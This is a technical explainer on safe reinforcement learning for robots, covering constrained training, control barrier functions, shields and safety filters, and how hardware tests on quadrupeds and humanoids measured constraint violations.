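# Hardware tests of shielded and constrained reinforcement learning on robots

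## How safety constraints enter a learned robot controller

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. In robotics, the program learns a policy, a function (usually a neural network) that turns sensor readings into commands. Robots controlled by such policies now walk over rough ground and assemble parts, and *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) also cites drones that outflew human champions. But a policy can earn a high reward without keeping the robot within its limits. A robot can walk well and still overload a motor, drive a joint into its stop or knock one leg against the other. Each breach of a stated limit is called a violation.

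Engineers have two main ways to make a learned controller respect safety limits. They can build the limits into training, which yields a constrained policy, or they can leave the policy as it is and add a safety filter, software on the robot that checks each command and changes those that would lead to a violation. Many robotics papers call any such filter a shield, a term from formal methods, the field of computer science that proves systems correct against a written specification. Engineers can also combine the two by running a filter over a constrained policy.

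### From the simulator to the motors

Deep reinforcement learning needs a very large number of trials, which a physical robot performs slowly. A legged robot also falls and cannot reliably return itself to a known starting position. Developers therefore train in a physics simulator, which can produce nearly a million steps of experience per second on a graphics processor (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2024, *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*). They then copy the trained network to the robot, where each decision requires only one pass through the network.

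Two loops then run on the robot at different speeds. In the slower one the policy reads the sensors and sets a target angle for each joint. In the faster one a motor controller turns that target into a torque, commonly by the proportional-derivative (PD) rule:

torque = k_p × (target angle − measured angle) − k_d × measured joint speed

The first term pulls the joint towards the target like a spring, and the second damps the movement. The gains k_p and k_d are fixed. Ha and colleagues give typical update rates of 50 Hz for the policy and 1,000 Hz for the torque. In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) ran the policy at 40 Hz and the controller beneath it at 400 Hz on the Unitree H1 humanoid. On the Kinova Gen3, a seven-joint arm, the rates were 100 Hz and 1,000 Hz.

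The joint never reaches its target angle during the motion. The policy in effect learns to control the torque by choosing the target, so Muraccioli and colleagues treat the torque as its real output. This matters for safety because a target angle well inside the joint's range can still produce excessive torque if the joint is far from it.

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between the simulator and the physical robot. Aljalbout and colleagues trace it to dynamics, perception, actuation and system design. For example, simulators rarely model the battery, whose voltage sags under load and lowers the torque the motors can deliver when the robot accelerates hard. Most simulators also treat feet and floors as rigid, though real ones deform. A policy can learn to exploit such errors, in which case its good behaviour in simulation depends on unrealistic physics.

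The same survey distinguishes this "reality gap" from the performance gap, which is the difference between the reward a policy earns in simulation and on the robot. A perfect simulator is unattainable, but a policy can transfer successfully without one if it tolerates the differences. A small performance gap does not establish that constraint violations stayed rare, because a policy may earn as much reward on the robot as in simulation while breaking limits that it respected in training.

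Developers usually build in tolerance through domain randomisation, which means varying the simulator's settings during training in the hope that the real robot falls somewhere inside the range. Ha and colleagues name Tan and colleagues (2018) among the first to apply the method to legged robots. Tan's group varied the robot's mass, friction, motor strength and latency, which is the delay between a measurement and a command based on it taking effect. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the method covers only what developers choose to vary. *World Models* (2026), another survey, describes a more basic limit. Randomisation changes the parameters of a fixed physics engine, so if the engine's model of contact has the wrong form, no parameter settings will make it match reality.

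Zero-shot transfer means running the policy on the robot with no further training. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) contrasts it with fine-tuning, which uses data from the real robot to correct the policy after transfer.

### Constraints in training

The usual mathematical frame for constrained training is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a rule for how the state changes after each action, and a reward. The constrained version adds a cost c and a budget d, and the training problem becomes:

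maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, γ is a discount factor just below 1 that gives later steps less weight, and E is the expected value, the average over many runs. To limit joint speed, a designer might set the cost to 1 at each step where a joint moves too fast and to 0 otherwise.

Several families of algorithm solve this problem approximately. Lagrangian methods subtract a weighted cost from the reward and increase the weight while the policy exceeds its cost limit. Constrained Policy Optimization keeps each update small enough to predict its effect on the cost. Constraints as Terminations, a simpler scheme for legged robots, does not use this formula. It ends a training episode with some probability whenever the robot breaks a limit, so violations reduce the future reward the policy can expect.

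The weakness of this constraint is the expectation E, which limits only the average cost across runs. Suppose that d is 0.1 and, for simplicity, that γ is 1. One policy exceeds the speed limit for a single step in every tenth run. Another completes 999 clean runs and exceeds the limit for 100 steps in the thousandth, which is two seconds at 50 Hz. Both satisfy the constraint because their average cost is 0.1. A cost of 1 also does not distinguish a joint that moved slightly too fast from one that moved fast enough to break something. A graded cost would fix this second problem, but the limit would still apply to an average and not to any single moment.

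*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) objects that a policy may meet its cost budget and still fail catastrophically on a rare run. Researchers have reduced this problem by capping the expected cost at each time step or by constraining the average cost over only the worst runs, but the paper notes that these are also statistical measures. Setting the budget d to zero solves the problem in theory, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if almost every run incurs no cost.

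Even then, the average is computed in simulation. Muraccioli and colleagues note that such guarantees weaken when the robot meets states unlike those in training, and that changing a limit requires retraining. However, constrained training adds no computation on the robot, and it can shape the whole movement around a limit, while a filter can only correct single commands.

### Constraints at run time

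A safety filter consists of a monitor and an intervention. The monitor checks whether a command from the task policy, the policy that performs the robot's task, would keep the robot safe. If it would not, the intervention changes the command. The formal definition in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) also includes a fallback policy that can keep the robot in safe states, which the intervention uses explicitly or implicitly. According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), most existing filters either replace an unsafe command or use optimisation to move it to a permitted one. The intervention rate is the share of control steps at which the filter changes the command.

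A monitor has to intervene before the robot breaks a limit, because by then it may be too late. A car heading for a cliff, for example, can still be on the road but too close to the edge to stop. The monitor therefore needs the safe set, which contains the states from which some sequence of commands keeps the robot within its limits indefinitely. Wang and colleagues computed this set for a simple car model on a simulated race track and found that it shrank inwards from the track's edges as speed rose. Filters take four main forms, which differ in how they find the safe set and in what they do at its boundary.

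Shields in the strict sense start from a written specification. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), the engineer writes the rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "next", and supplies a coarse, finite-state model of the environment. An algorithm then treats control as a game in which the environment makes any move the model permits and the controller responds with an action. The controller loses if a forbidden state ever occurs, and the safe set consists of the positions from which it can always avoid losing. The shield can act before the policy chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions (a preemptive shield), or afterward, by replacing an unsafe choice (a post-posed shield).

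The running example is a 100-litre water tank. The inflow is 1 to 2 litres a second when the valve is open, the outflow may be zero, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow could add 6 more. This limit follows from the rules and the model rather than being set by an engineer. The guarantee holds only while the real tank behaves as the model permits.

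All the experiments in that founding paper were simulations, including the one on a self-driving car, so they soundly demonstrate the algorithm but provide no evidence about a physical vehicle. The simulated car moved 3 pixels per step around a block in a world 480 pixels square. With the shield it never hit a wall, while the unshielded learner was still crashing at the end of training.

Joint angles and speeds vary continuously, and the other forms of filter work on them directly. A control barrier function (CBF) is a function h of the robot's state that is zero at the edge of the safe set and positive inside it. The filter admits only commands that satisfy

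rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the safe set h may fall quickly; near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge not at all. Among the commands that pass, the filter takes the one closest to the request. If the command enters the equations of motion linearly, as motor torques do, this search is a quadratic program (QP), a type of optimisation that a computer can solve afresh at every control step. The hard part is finding h. Wang and colleagues stress that no universal recipe exists, and that a valid choice often describes a smaller safe set than the robot really has.

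A safety value function removes that arbitrariness. It assigns to each state the worst safety margin that the robot will meet from there if it acts as safely as it can:

V(state) = max over all control signals of [ min over all future times of the margin ]

States with V of zero or more make up the largest possible safe set. The filter lets the task policy act unchanged until V reaches zero, then switches to the safest available action. In principle this interferes as little as possible, but a policy that keeps pushing towards the boundary can cause rapid switching and jerky motion. Numerical solutions are also hard to scale because they store V on a grid over all the state variables. At 50 points per variable, the five-variable car needs about 310 million points, and a sixth variable would raise that to nearly 16 billion. For walking robots and fast cars, researchers train a neural network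 to approximate V, and the guarantee then depends on how accurate the approximation is.

The last form checks each command by predicting its outcome, instead of computing a safe set in advance. At every control step, the filter uses a model of the robot to predict its path if it executed the proposed command and then switched to a backup controller. The filter allows the command if that path stays within the limits and ends somewhere known to be safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) calls this kind of monitor implicit, and calls monitors that rely on a set computed offline explicit. This requires running a simulation or an optimisation within every control step, and somebody has to supply the backup controller.

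### A joint close to its speed limit

The CBF rule for joint speed is simple enough to work by hand. Muraccioli and colleagues take h to be the limit minus the current speed and α(h) to be λh, where λ is a positive gain. Since h falls exactly as fast as the joint accelerates, the condition reduces to

acceleration ≤ λ × (limit − speed)

If a joint with a limit of 2 rad/s is moving at 1.9 rad/s and λ = 20 per second, the permitted acceleration is 20 × (2 − 1.9) = 2 rad/s². If the policy's command amounts to 10 rad/s², the QP reduces it to 2, the nearest permitted value. At 1.5 rad/s the same command would pass unchanged, because the bound there is exactly 10. The bound is zero at 2 rad/s and negative above that speed, so the filter forces a joint that exceeds the limit to brake. A joint that always accelerates as hard as the rule permits halves the gap between its speed and the limit about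 every 35 milliseconds and never crosses the limit, provided that the model is accurate and the command takes effect without delay.

Without the filter, an acceleration of 10 rad/s² would carry the joint to its limit in 10 milliseconds, or one step of a policy running at 100 Hz. A filter in a 1 kHz motor loop recalculates ten times in that interval, which is a good reason to put it there rather than alongside the policy.

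A filter that switches according to a safety value function V would treat this joint differently. Because the joint can always brake, it need not get any closer to its limit, so V is the remaining 0.1 rad/s. The filter would pass the request for 10 rad/s² unchanged until the speed reached 2 rad/s, then apply full braking.

Position limits take one more step, because acceleration changes position only by way of speed. The rule of Muraccioli and colleagues then involves both the speed and the angle that remains:

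acceleration ≤ −λ × speed + (λ² / 4ζ²) × remaining angle

with ζ a damping factor of at least 1. With λ = 20 and ζ = 1, a joint that moves at 0.5 rad/s and has 0.05 rad left before its stop must slow down at 5 rad/s² or more, although the speed rule alone would let it accelerate at 30. The QP applies both rules and the tighter one governs. If the motor is too weak to brake that hard, no command satisfies every constraint and the QP has no solution. The robot then needs a fallback controller, and how much of a reported success belongs to that controller is a matter of dispute. The gain λ is itself a human choice: at λ = 100 the filter would have let the original request through at 1.9 rad/s. Muraccioli and colleagues tuned their gains by trial for each robot.

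### Training behind a filter

Developers disagree about whether to switch the filter on during training as well. Muraccioli and colleagues train without it because, they argue, strict limits may restrict exploration and slow learning. Earlier work in control had also reported that a policy that does not account for its filter may repeatedly attempt the same unsafe action. However, Oh and colleagues proved that a policy trained behind a perfect filter can in the limit earn as much reward as the best safe policy, provided that the same filter stays on afterwards. They define a perfect filter as one that intervenes only when a command would take the robot out of the largest possible safe set. They tested the result on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks, and saw no violations in training. The proof applies less directly to a physical robot, whose filter works from an approximate model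 and usually guards a set smaller than the largest possible one.

### What to ask of a hardware test

Three questions decide how much a test on a physical robot can support.

- What did the researchers measure on the robot itself? Falls and collisions damage machines, so many papers put a few minutes of physical operation beside hundreds of simulated trials. Muraccioli and colleagues, for instance, measured how long their humanoid stayed up only in simulation, and gave hardware risk as one reason.
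- What did they compare it with? The most informative comparison runs the same policy on the same robot with the filter on and off. A record of zero violations proves little if the policy alone would have committed none.
- How much help came from hand-made parts? Backup controllers, tuned gains, added safety margins and a person with a stop button can all prevent an accident that the paper's headline method would have let happen.

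## Constrained policies run on legged robots without a runtime filter

The simplest hardware test of constrained training is to copy the policy to the robot and run it without a filter. *Guided Constrained Policy Optimization* (Gangapurwala, Mitchell and Havoutis, 2020) is an early example on a quadruped. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* that this method still relied on a generator of reference movements and on hand-weighted penalties for several of the limits. From 2023 onwards, researchers tried to remove that manual work.

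### Constraints against penalties on a wheeled quadruped

Most developers of walking robots handle joint limits by adding a penalty to the reward and tuning its weight by trial and error. *Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion* (Lee, Schroth and colleagues, 2023) compares this practice with constrained training. It starts from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that trains the policy together with a critic, a second network that predicts how much reward will follow from a given state. The constrained versions add a cost critic, which predicts future violations, and differ mainly in how they weigh predicted reward against predicted violations.

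One version, P3O, subtracts κ × (expected cost − limit) from the objective while the policy exceeds the limit, and nothing otherwise. Lee and colleagues rescaled the reward and cost signals to the same spread, so that κ = 1 always gives them equal weight, and called the result N-P3O. They trained the ANYmal C quadruped in simulation to walk on flat ground with joint speeds below 6 rad/s and a cost limit of zero. PPO without the constraint exceeded the speed limit an average of 533 times per episode. N-P3O exceeded it 0.49 times and earned about 3% less reward. Four other methods had between 0.96 and 1.33 violations per episode, and a fifth had 15.8.

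The cost limit was zero, but no policy that walked well reached zero violations, even in the simulator. The settings that came closest had 0.02 violations per episode, but their reward was at most an eighth of normal.

The choice of cost function also affected how often and by how much the policy broke the speed limit. In a further simulated comparison, a cost of 1 for any breach, however small, led to 0.53 violations per episode. A cost that grew with the square of the excess speed led to 2.77 violations per episode, but the average excess was more than a third smaller. A designer therefore has to decide whether frequent small breaches or rare larger ones do more harm to the robot.

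Lee and colleagues deployed only N-P3O on the physical robot, a quadruped with wheels on its feet, so the study doesn't show whether the other methods would have transferred. They chose N-P3O largely because it needed the least tuning. It worked at κ = 1, whereas plain P3O fell below one violation per episode only on the fifth attempt, at κ = 120. *Exploring Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024), the conference version of the study, covers five algorithms and three robot models.

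The hardware test used a speed limit of 6 rad/s and a torque limit of 75 Nm, well below the motors' physical limits of about 8 rad/s and about 100 Nm. The comparison policy was trained using ordinary PPO with penalties for violating the same limits, which makes this one of the few studies with a proper baseline on hardware. On the robot, both policies broke the speed and torque limits but kept the others, such as those on joint positions and body contacts.

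When commanded to cross a 20 cm block at 1 m/s, the robot slowed before stepping down under N-P3O. Its joint speed exceeded the limit in two short peaks, and its torque stayed within bounds. Under the penalty-trained policy, the robot sped up before the drop and exceeded the limits far more, both when its front wheels hit the block and when its front legs landed. In a second test, the robot stepped sideways at a commanded 1 m/s, the highest sideways speed in training. Under N-P3O, it took longer, slower strides and exceeded the joint-speed limit less often. It also followed the command slightly better, with an error of 0.276 m/s against 0.296 m/s, although it did not reach the commanded speed under either policy.

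These hardware results are recorded traces of the robot's motion, without a count of violations over repeated trials, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The gap also depends on how well the group tuned the penalties in the comparison policy, since heavier penalties might have narrowed it.

### Eleven constraints and one retuned coefficient

Kim and colleagues wanted to shorten reward tuning, which they say can take months, whereas they present safety as the concern of earlier work. They used three reward terms, for following the commanded velocity, using little torque and moving smoothly, while reward designers often use ten or more. They expressed the robot's physical limits and walking style as 11 constraints of two types.

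A probabilistic constraint caps how often an unwanted event happens. The cost is 1 at each step where the event happens and 0 otherwise, so the average cost is the event's probability. Kim and colleagues capped most such probabilities at 0.025. For joint angles, speeds and torques, each joint outside its range adds one twelfth to the step's cost on a twelve-joint robot. An average constraint caps the mean of a physical quantity, and suits quantities that cannot stay at zero. For example, a foot on a slippery surface will slide a little, so the designer limits its average sliding speed to 0.2 m/s.

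The training algorithm modifies an earlier method called Interior-point Policy Optimization. It adds a logarithmic barrier for each constraint k to the expected reward J:

maximise J + Σ log(d_k − J_k) / t

Here J_k is the expected discounted cost, d_k is its limit, and t = 100 sets how sharply the barrier rises. The slope of each barrier is 1 / (t × remaining margin), where the margin is d_k − J_k. The slope is 0.01 at a margin of 1 and rises to 1 at a margin of 0.01. A constraint therefore has almost no effect on the policy update when it is easily satisfied and a strong effect near its limit.

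The barrier's logarithm is undefined when a cost exceeds its limit, and a randomly initialised policy breaks many limits at once. Kim and colleagues therefore set a temporary limit at each update, equal to the larger of the true limit and the current cost plus 2% of the true limit. If the true limit is 2.5 and the current cost is 50, the temporary limit is 50.05. The policy starts just inside this limit, where the barrier is steep, and the limit falls with the cost until it reaches the true limit. A single network with one output per constraint predicts all the costs, which keeps the extra computation small.

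The two 2023 studies disagree about which algorithm is better. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, P3O settled close to the limits and sometimes crossed them, because its penalty vanishes as soon as the policy meets them. The barrier method kept a margin and earned more reward. Lee and colleagues found the barrier method too sensitive to its threshold, but they did not use a moving limit and wanted zero violations, whereas a logarithmic barrier only works with a limit above zero.

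Seven robots learned to walk this way in simulation, from an 11 kg quadruped to the 135 kg humanoid Atlas. Kim and colleagues retuned only one of the three reward coefficients, the one for torque. They also adjusted some constraints, such as the required foot clearance, to suit each robot, and set Atlas's hip range by hand after watching videos of it walking.

Hardware tests covered only two of the seven robots, the quadrupeds Raibo and Mini-cheetah. The group had found the coefficients by trial and error on Raibo, the reference robot, so the Mini-cheetah was the only physical test of the claim that changing one coefficient is enough for a new robot. Its torque coefficient rose from 0.005 to 0.03. Both robots crossed stairs, loose planks, slippery hills and hidden obstacles without cameras. Raibo ran at 2 m/s on grass and climbed slopes of about 32° at 1 m/s.

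Kim and colleagues also measured violations on hardware, from about 25 minutes of Raibo's outdoor sensor data:

| Constraint | Limit | Raibo in simulation | Raibo on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angle | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Joint speed | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Joint torque | 0.025 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

All three stayed well within budget, but the budget is loose. Twelve joints at the policy's 100 Hz give 1,200 readings a second, so a limit of 0.025 permits 30 readings a second outside the range. By the same calculation, the hardware figure for torque corresponds to 2.4 a second. The robot had no sensor for some other constraints, such as contact between its body and the ground, and the group did not verify those outdoors.

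The robot also ran a student policy that had never trained under the constraints. A teacher policy learned with them in simulation, using information that a real robot lacks, such as the exact friction of the ground. The student then learned to copy the teacher's commands from sensor readings alone. The low hardware figures suggest that the copying preserved the limits on these routes.

Kim and colleagues compared their constrained policy with a reward-only policy in simulation. With a 12-term reward tuned for Raibo, the heavier ANYmal C followed commands poorly, while their own method worked on both robots. On the simulated Raibo, the reward-only policy followed commands more closely, with an error of 0.359 against 0.498 for the constrained policy. Changing the shape of the tracking reward and readjusting its coefficients lowered the constrained policy's error to 0.367. These results support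 the claim about engineering effort, but they do not establish that constraints reduced violations on the physical Raibo, because no reward-only policy ran on it.

### Cutting off future reward

Both methods need a cost critic and a rule for balancing cost against reward. *Constraints as Terminations* (CaT; Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) needs neither. Each violation puts all later reward at risk, so the ordinary critic can predict the resulting loss of reward. The method works in four steps at each moment of simulated training.

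1. The program measures how far each constraint is exceeded, and counts zero if the robot is within the limit.
2. It divides each excess by the largest recent excess for that constraint, a running average that it updates after every batch of experience. The result lies between 0 and 1.
3. It multiplies each result by that constraint's maximum termination probability and takes the largest product as δ.
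4. It multiplies the current reward and all later rewards by 1 − δ.

Suppose the torque limit is 3 Nm, the largest recent excess is 1 Nm and the maximum probability is 0.25. A joint that reaches 3.4 Nm gives δ = 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, so later rewards count for 90% of their value. If the joint stays there for ten steps, they count for about 35%. The violation reduces later rewards but doesn't stop the simulated robot from walking, so the policy can learn how to get back within the limit. Rewards must never be negative, because otherwise a policy could gain by breaking a limit to escape future losses.

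Chane-Sane and colleagues sorted their more than 60 constraints into two groups. Knee or trunk collisions and forceful foot impacts were "hard" constraints, with a maximum probability of 1. The rest, including torque, were "soft", with a maximum that rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. When they made every constraint hard, the simulated robot learned nothing, probably because an untrained robot always violates at least one and so never receives any reward.

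In simulation on flat ground, CaT exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% for the group's own version of N-P3O, and earned more reward. The comparison may be unfair to N-P3O because the group trained it with graded costs. Lee and colleagues had used all-or-nothing costs and found that graded ones led to more violations.

The hardware was Solo-12, a light quadruped with twelve joints and a torque limit of 3 Nm. The policy ran at 50 Hz on a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer. Motion-capture cameras tracked the robot's position on a known course, and a computer used this to look up the height of the ground around it. The robot did not perceive the terrain with its own sensors.

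Three versions ran on the robot. The "tracking rewards" version rewards the policy for following the commanded velocity, while the "tracking constraints" version makes following it another constraint. Both drop style constraints, such as a level trunk, on uneven ground, but the third version keeps them active on all terrain. Each cell gives the success rate, then the share of time in which at least one joint exceeded the torque limit. Both figures come from 40 attempts on the robot, ten for each of four trained policies.

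| Obstacle | Tracking rewards | Tracking constraints | Style always active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, forwards | 100% / 0.08% | 97.5% / 0.5% | 50% / 2.5% |
| Stairs, sideways | 42.5% / 0.3% | 85% / 1.8% | 40% / 4.8% |
| Slope | 97.5% / 0.3% | 95% / 1.2% | 30% / 2.0% |
| Platform | 77.5% / 1.1% | 85% / 3.4% | 17.5% / 5.4% |
| Average | 79.4% / 0.5% | 90.6% / 1.7% | 34.4% / 3.7% |

The platform was 24 cm high, about the height of the robot's trunk. Chane-Sane and colleagues published the knee torques from one climb, which stayed within 3 Nm. The averages in the table show that not every climb stayed within that limit.

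With tracking rewards, the robot often refused to walk sideways over the stairs, which partly explains its low torque violation rate there. With tracking constraints, it succeeded twice as often but spent six times as long above the torque limit. Chane-Sane and colleagues suspect that this version explores riskier movements to satisfy the task constraint. The formula for δ allows this because it takes only the largest product, so a mild torque violation does not increase δ while the robot is already failing to follow its command.

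With 40 successes in 40 attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7% at the 95% confidence level. The larger gap in the evidence is that no policy without the torque constraint ran on Solo-12, so the table does not show how many violations CaT prevented. The third version also trained with CaT, so its poor results show that rigid style rules hinder climbing.

### A filter that stays in the simulator

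Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, combined constrained training with a CBF filter, then removed the filter before the robot walked. In simulation, the policy proposes a velocity, the filter corrects it if necessary, and the simulated robot executes the result. With a single constraint, the QP has a closed-form solution, so the filter adds little computation to the thousands of parallel simulations.

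Suppose a robot is walking straight at an obstacle, the remaining gap h is 0.5 m, and α(h) is h times 1 per second. The rule then lets the robot close the gap at no more than 0.5 m/s. If the policy proposes 0.8 m/s, the filter cuts the forward speed to 0.5 m/s and leaves any sideways motion unchanged.

The filter alone would teach the policy little, since the simulated robot stays safe whatever the policy proposes. Yang and colleagues therefore added a reward term with two parts. The first is the amount by which the proposal broke the CBF condition, here −0.3. The second depends on the size of the correction:

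exp(−correction² / σ²) − 1

With σ = 0.5 m/s, this comes to about −0.3 in the example, and it cannot fall below −1. The policy's reward is highest when its proposals need no correction.

Yang and colleagues tested each part separately on a simulated point that had to reach a goal among obstacles, in 1,000 random layouts. These are the success rates:

| Used in training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
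|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

When run without a filter, the policy trained with the filter but no reward term did worse than one that had never been trained with a filter, because it had come to depend on the corrections. Yang and colleagues present training with both the filter and the reward term as the remedy, but the reward term alone did nearly as well, succeeding on eight fewer layouts per thousand. The gap widened when the group disturbed the motion with random noise, with success rates of 91.7% for the combination and 87.6% for the reward term alone. Removing the runtime filter from the best policy still raised its failure rate from 1% to 7.3%, a serious increase if a failure means a collision.

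The group proved that the filter keeps its guarantee in a simulator with small time steps, but only for a point that moves at exactly the commanded velocity. A humanoid does not move this way, so the proof does not cover the robot in the hardware trials.

That robot was a Unitree G1, with a policy that controlled the twelve leg joints at 50 Hz. In the obstacle trial, a depth camera located the obstacles. The policy received commands that would have led to a collision, but the robot changed its velocity and walked around the obstacles. It then climbed wooden-pallet steps, each 14 cm high and 30 cm deep, with no view of the terrain. Outdoors, it climbed concrete stairs with risers of 14 and 15 cm.

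The most informative hardware trial used stairs 30 cm high. The robot climbed up and down them with the CBF-RL policy, while a policy trained without the CBF additions clipped a riser and stumbled. Yang and colleagues report no number of attempts, success rate or collision count for any of the physical trials, so the results are qualitative. The stair training also included a revised reward for foot height and a penalty on forces at the swinging foot. If the comparison policy lacked these, the barrier may explain only part of the difference.

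Yang and colleagues say they left the filter off because the robot has limited computing power and noisy estimates of its own state. The first reason is now weaker, since Morton, Mohnot and Pavone (2026), in *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots*, ran filters for the same robot model at more than 1,000 Hz. Noise is a harder problem for a filter, although the CBF-RL policy relied on the same camera to locate obstacles.

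### Outside the tested conditions

Trials without failures on stairs and slopes are no evidence of what a policy without a runtime filter will command in a state unlike those in its training. Solo-12, for instance, always received an accurate map of the ground, so its trials did not test what happens when a robot relies on its own camera and the camera data for a step is wrong.

Policies can also violate limits that their designers knew in advance. Morton and colleagues ran simulations of TWIST2, a policy that makes a humanoid copy a person's movements. When the person's movement crossed the arms, the robot's arms collided. They still touched after the group corrected the reference movement to keep them apart. Developers of such policies usually discourage self-collision through the reward rather than a formal constraint, so this result is only indirect evidence about constrained training.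 Muraccioli and colleagues later provided more direct evidence when they counted 10.04 violations per second on a physical Unitree H1 running a constrained policy without a runtime filter.

These tests lack a control policy with the same task reward and no constraints, run on the same robot over the same course. Researchers have a good reason to avoid running one, since it could wreck the robot. Tight limits like those of Lee and colleagues offer a way around this. If the training limit is 6 rad/s and the motor can safely reach 8 rad/s, an unconstrained policy can exceed the training limit many times, under supervision, before it comes close to the motor's limit.

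## Quadruped trials with the safety filter on and off

Two studies from 2024 tested quadrupeds with a safety filter on and off. In one, researchers pulled the robot with a rope or sent it over foam mounds, and counted falls. In the other, the robot crossed an obstacle course, and researchers counted collisions. Both used ten runs per condition, so chance could easily explain some of the differences.

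### A fallback controller trained against an opponent

In *Gameplay Filters*, Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024) built a filter to keep a quadruped from falling, where a fall means that any part other than a foot touches the ground. The filter uses 36 variables to describe the robot's full motion: the position and orientation of the torso, the angles of twelve joints, and the speed of each. That is far too many variables for a grid, so the filter predicts the outcome of each command in a physics simulator.

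This prediction needs a fallback controller and an assumption about what could go wrong. The group trained a neural network for each and made the two compete in simulation. The fallback network moves the joints, while an adversary network pushes or pulls the torso in any direction with up to 50 N, roughly the weight of 5 kg. The group's main argument against relying on domain randomisation here is that random pushes of the same strength would rarely include the most harmful one.

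The fallback wins a round if the robot reaches a stable stance without falling first. Nguyen and colleagues defined this stance by hand. All four feet are on the ground, the torso is low, and the robot moves at less than 0.2 m/s and turns at less than 10° per second about each axis. From there a simple position controller can hold the legs still. Two margins express the rules as numbers: g is negative when the robot has fallen, and ℓ is zero or more when it is in the stable stance. The value of a state is then

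V(now) = max over joint commands of [ min over pushes of min{ g, max( ℓ, V(next) ) } ]

The inner maximum is zero or more if the robot is already in the stance or can reach it later. The minimum with g makes V negative if the robot falls on the way. If V is zero or more, the fallback can reach the stance whatever the adversary does. During training, a critic network learns to estimate V, the fallback learns commands that raise the estimate, and the adversary learns pushes that lower it.

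On the robot, the filter repeats three steps.

1. It copies the robot's estimated state into the simulator.
2. It simulates the task policy's next command, followed by the fallback controller, for up to 3 seconds. The adversary pushes the simulated robot throughout.
3. If the simulated robot reaches the stable stance without falling, the task policy stays in control until the next check. Otherwise the fallback controller takes over.

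A separate computer ran these checks about 3.5 times a second and exchanged data with the robot by radio.

Requiring a stable stance is stricter than requiring three seconds without a fall, and the difference matters when the prediction is short. In simulation, the filter with the stance requirement prevented every fall even when it predicted only 10 steps ahead, although it intervened more often. A version that checked only for falls did worse than no filter at short horizons, because it allowed commands that led to a fall just after the prediction ended.

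A check that ends in a fall is more reliable than one that doesn't. If the simulated robot falls, the check has found a specific push within the 50 N limit that would defeat the fallback, at least in the simulator. If the robot stays up, the adversary may not have tried the worst push, since Nguyen and colleagues had no proof that their training finds it. They advise against relying on the filter alone in a system where a failure would be unacceptable.

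*MAGICS* (2024) partly fills this gap with a training method that provably converges to a solution, but only a local one, so a different kind of push could still be worse. It also reports better results than the earlier neural controller in simulation and in physical pulling tests. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses this method to train filters for robots that compete against each other, where a hostile opponent replaces the external push.

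### Ropes and foam mounds

The first test robot was the Spirit S40, a quadruped made by Ghost Robotics. Its task policy was a hand-written gait that planned foot movements and converted them to joint angles. Only the filter had learned parts, so these trials show whether a learned filter can protect a conventional controller, but not whether it can protect a learned task policy.

In the rope test, someone pulled on the walking robot with a rope attached to a force gauge, which gave a warning at 80% and 100% of the 50 N limit. In the terrain test, the robot crossed a 2 by 4 metre area with a 15° slope along one edge and two foam mounds, 5 and 15 cm high. The filter had been trained only on flat ground.

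Nguyen and colleagues compared their filter with a simpler one that skips the simulation and intervenes when the critic's estimate drops below a tuned threshold. All the figures in this table come from the physical robot:

| Spirit S40 | Gameplay filter | Critic filter | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rope: runs without a fall | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Rope: pulls withstood | 53 of 56 | 22 of 28 | 6 of 16 |
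| Rope: pulls withstood, up to about 55 N | 33 of 35 | 10 of 15 | 1 of 5 |
| Rope: intervention rate | 17% | 10% | – |
| Terrain: runs without a fall | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Terrain: intervention rate | 19% | 22% | – |
| Terrain: average time to goal in successful runs | 41.2 s | 33.5 s | 16.4 s |

Each of the three failed rope runs with the gameplay filter included a pull of at least 52.7 N, slightly above the limit used in training. With the critic filter, the robot fell in one run where the force never exceeded 40 N, and without a filter it fell in one where the force never exceeded 41.4 N.

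On the terrain, the gameplay filter prevented every fall, but the robot took two and a half times as long to reach the goal as it did in successful runs without a filter. The critic filter changed an even larger share of commands, yet the robot fell as often as it did with no filter, so a high intervention rate does not show that a filter is preventing accidents.

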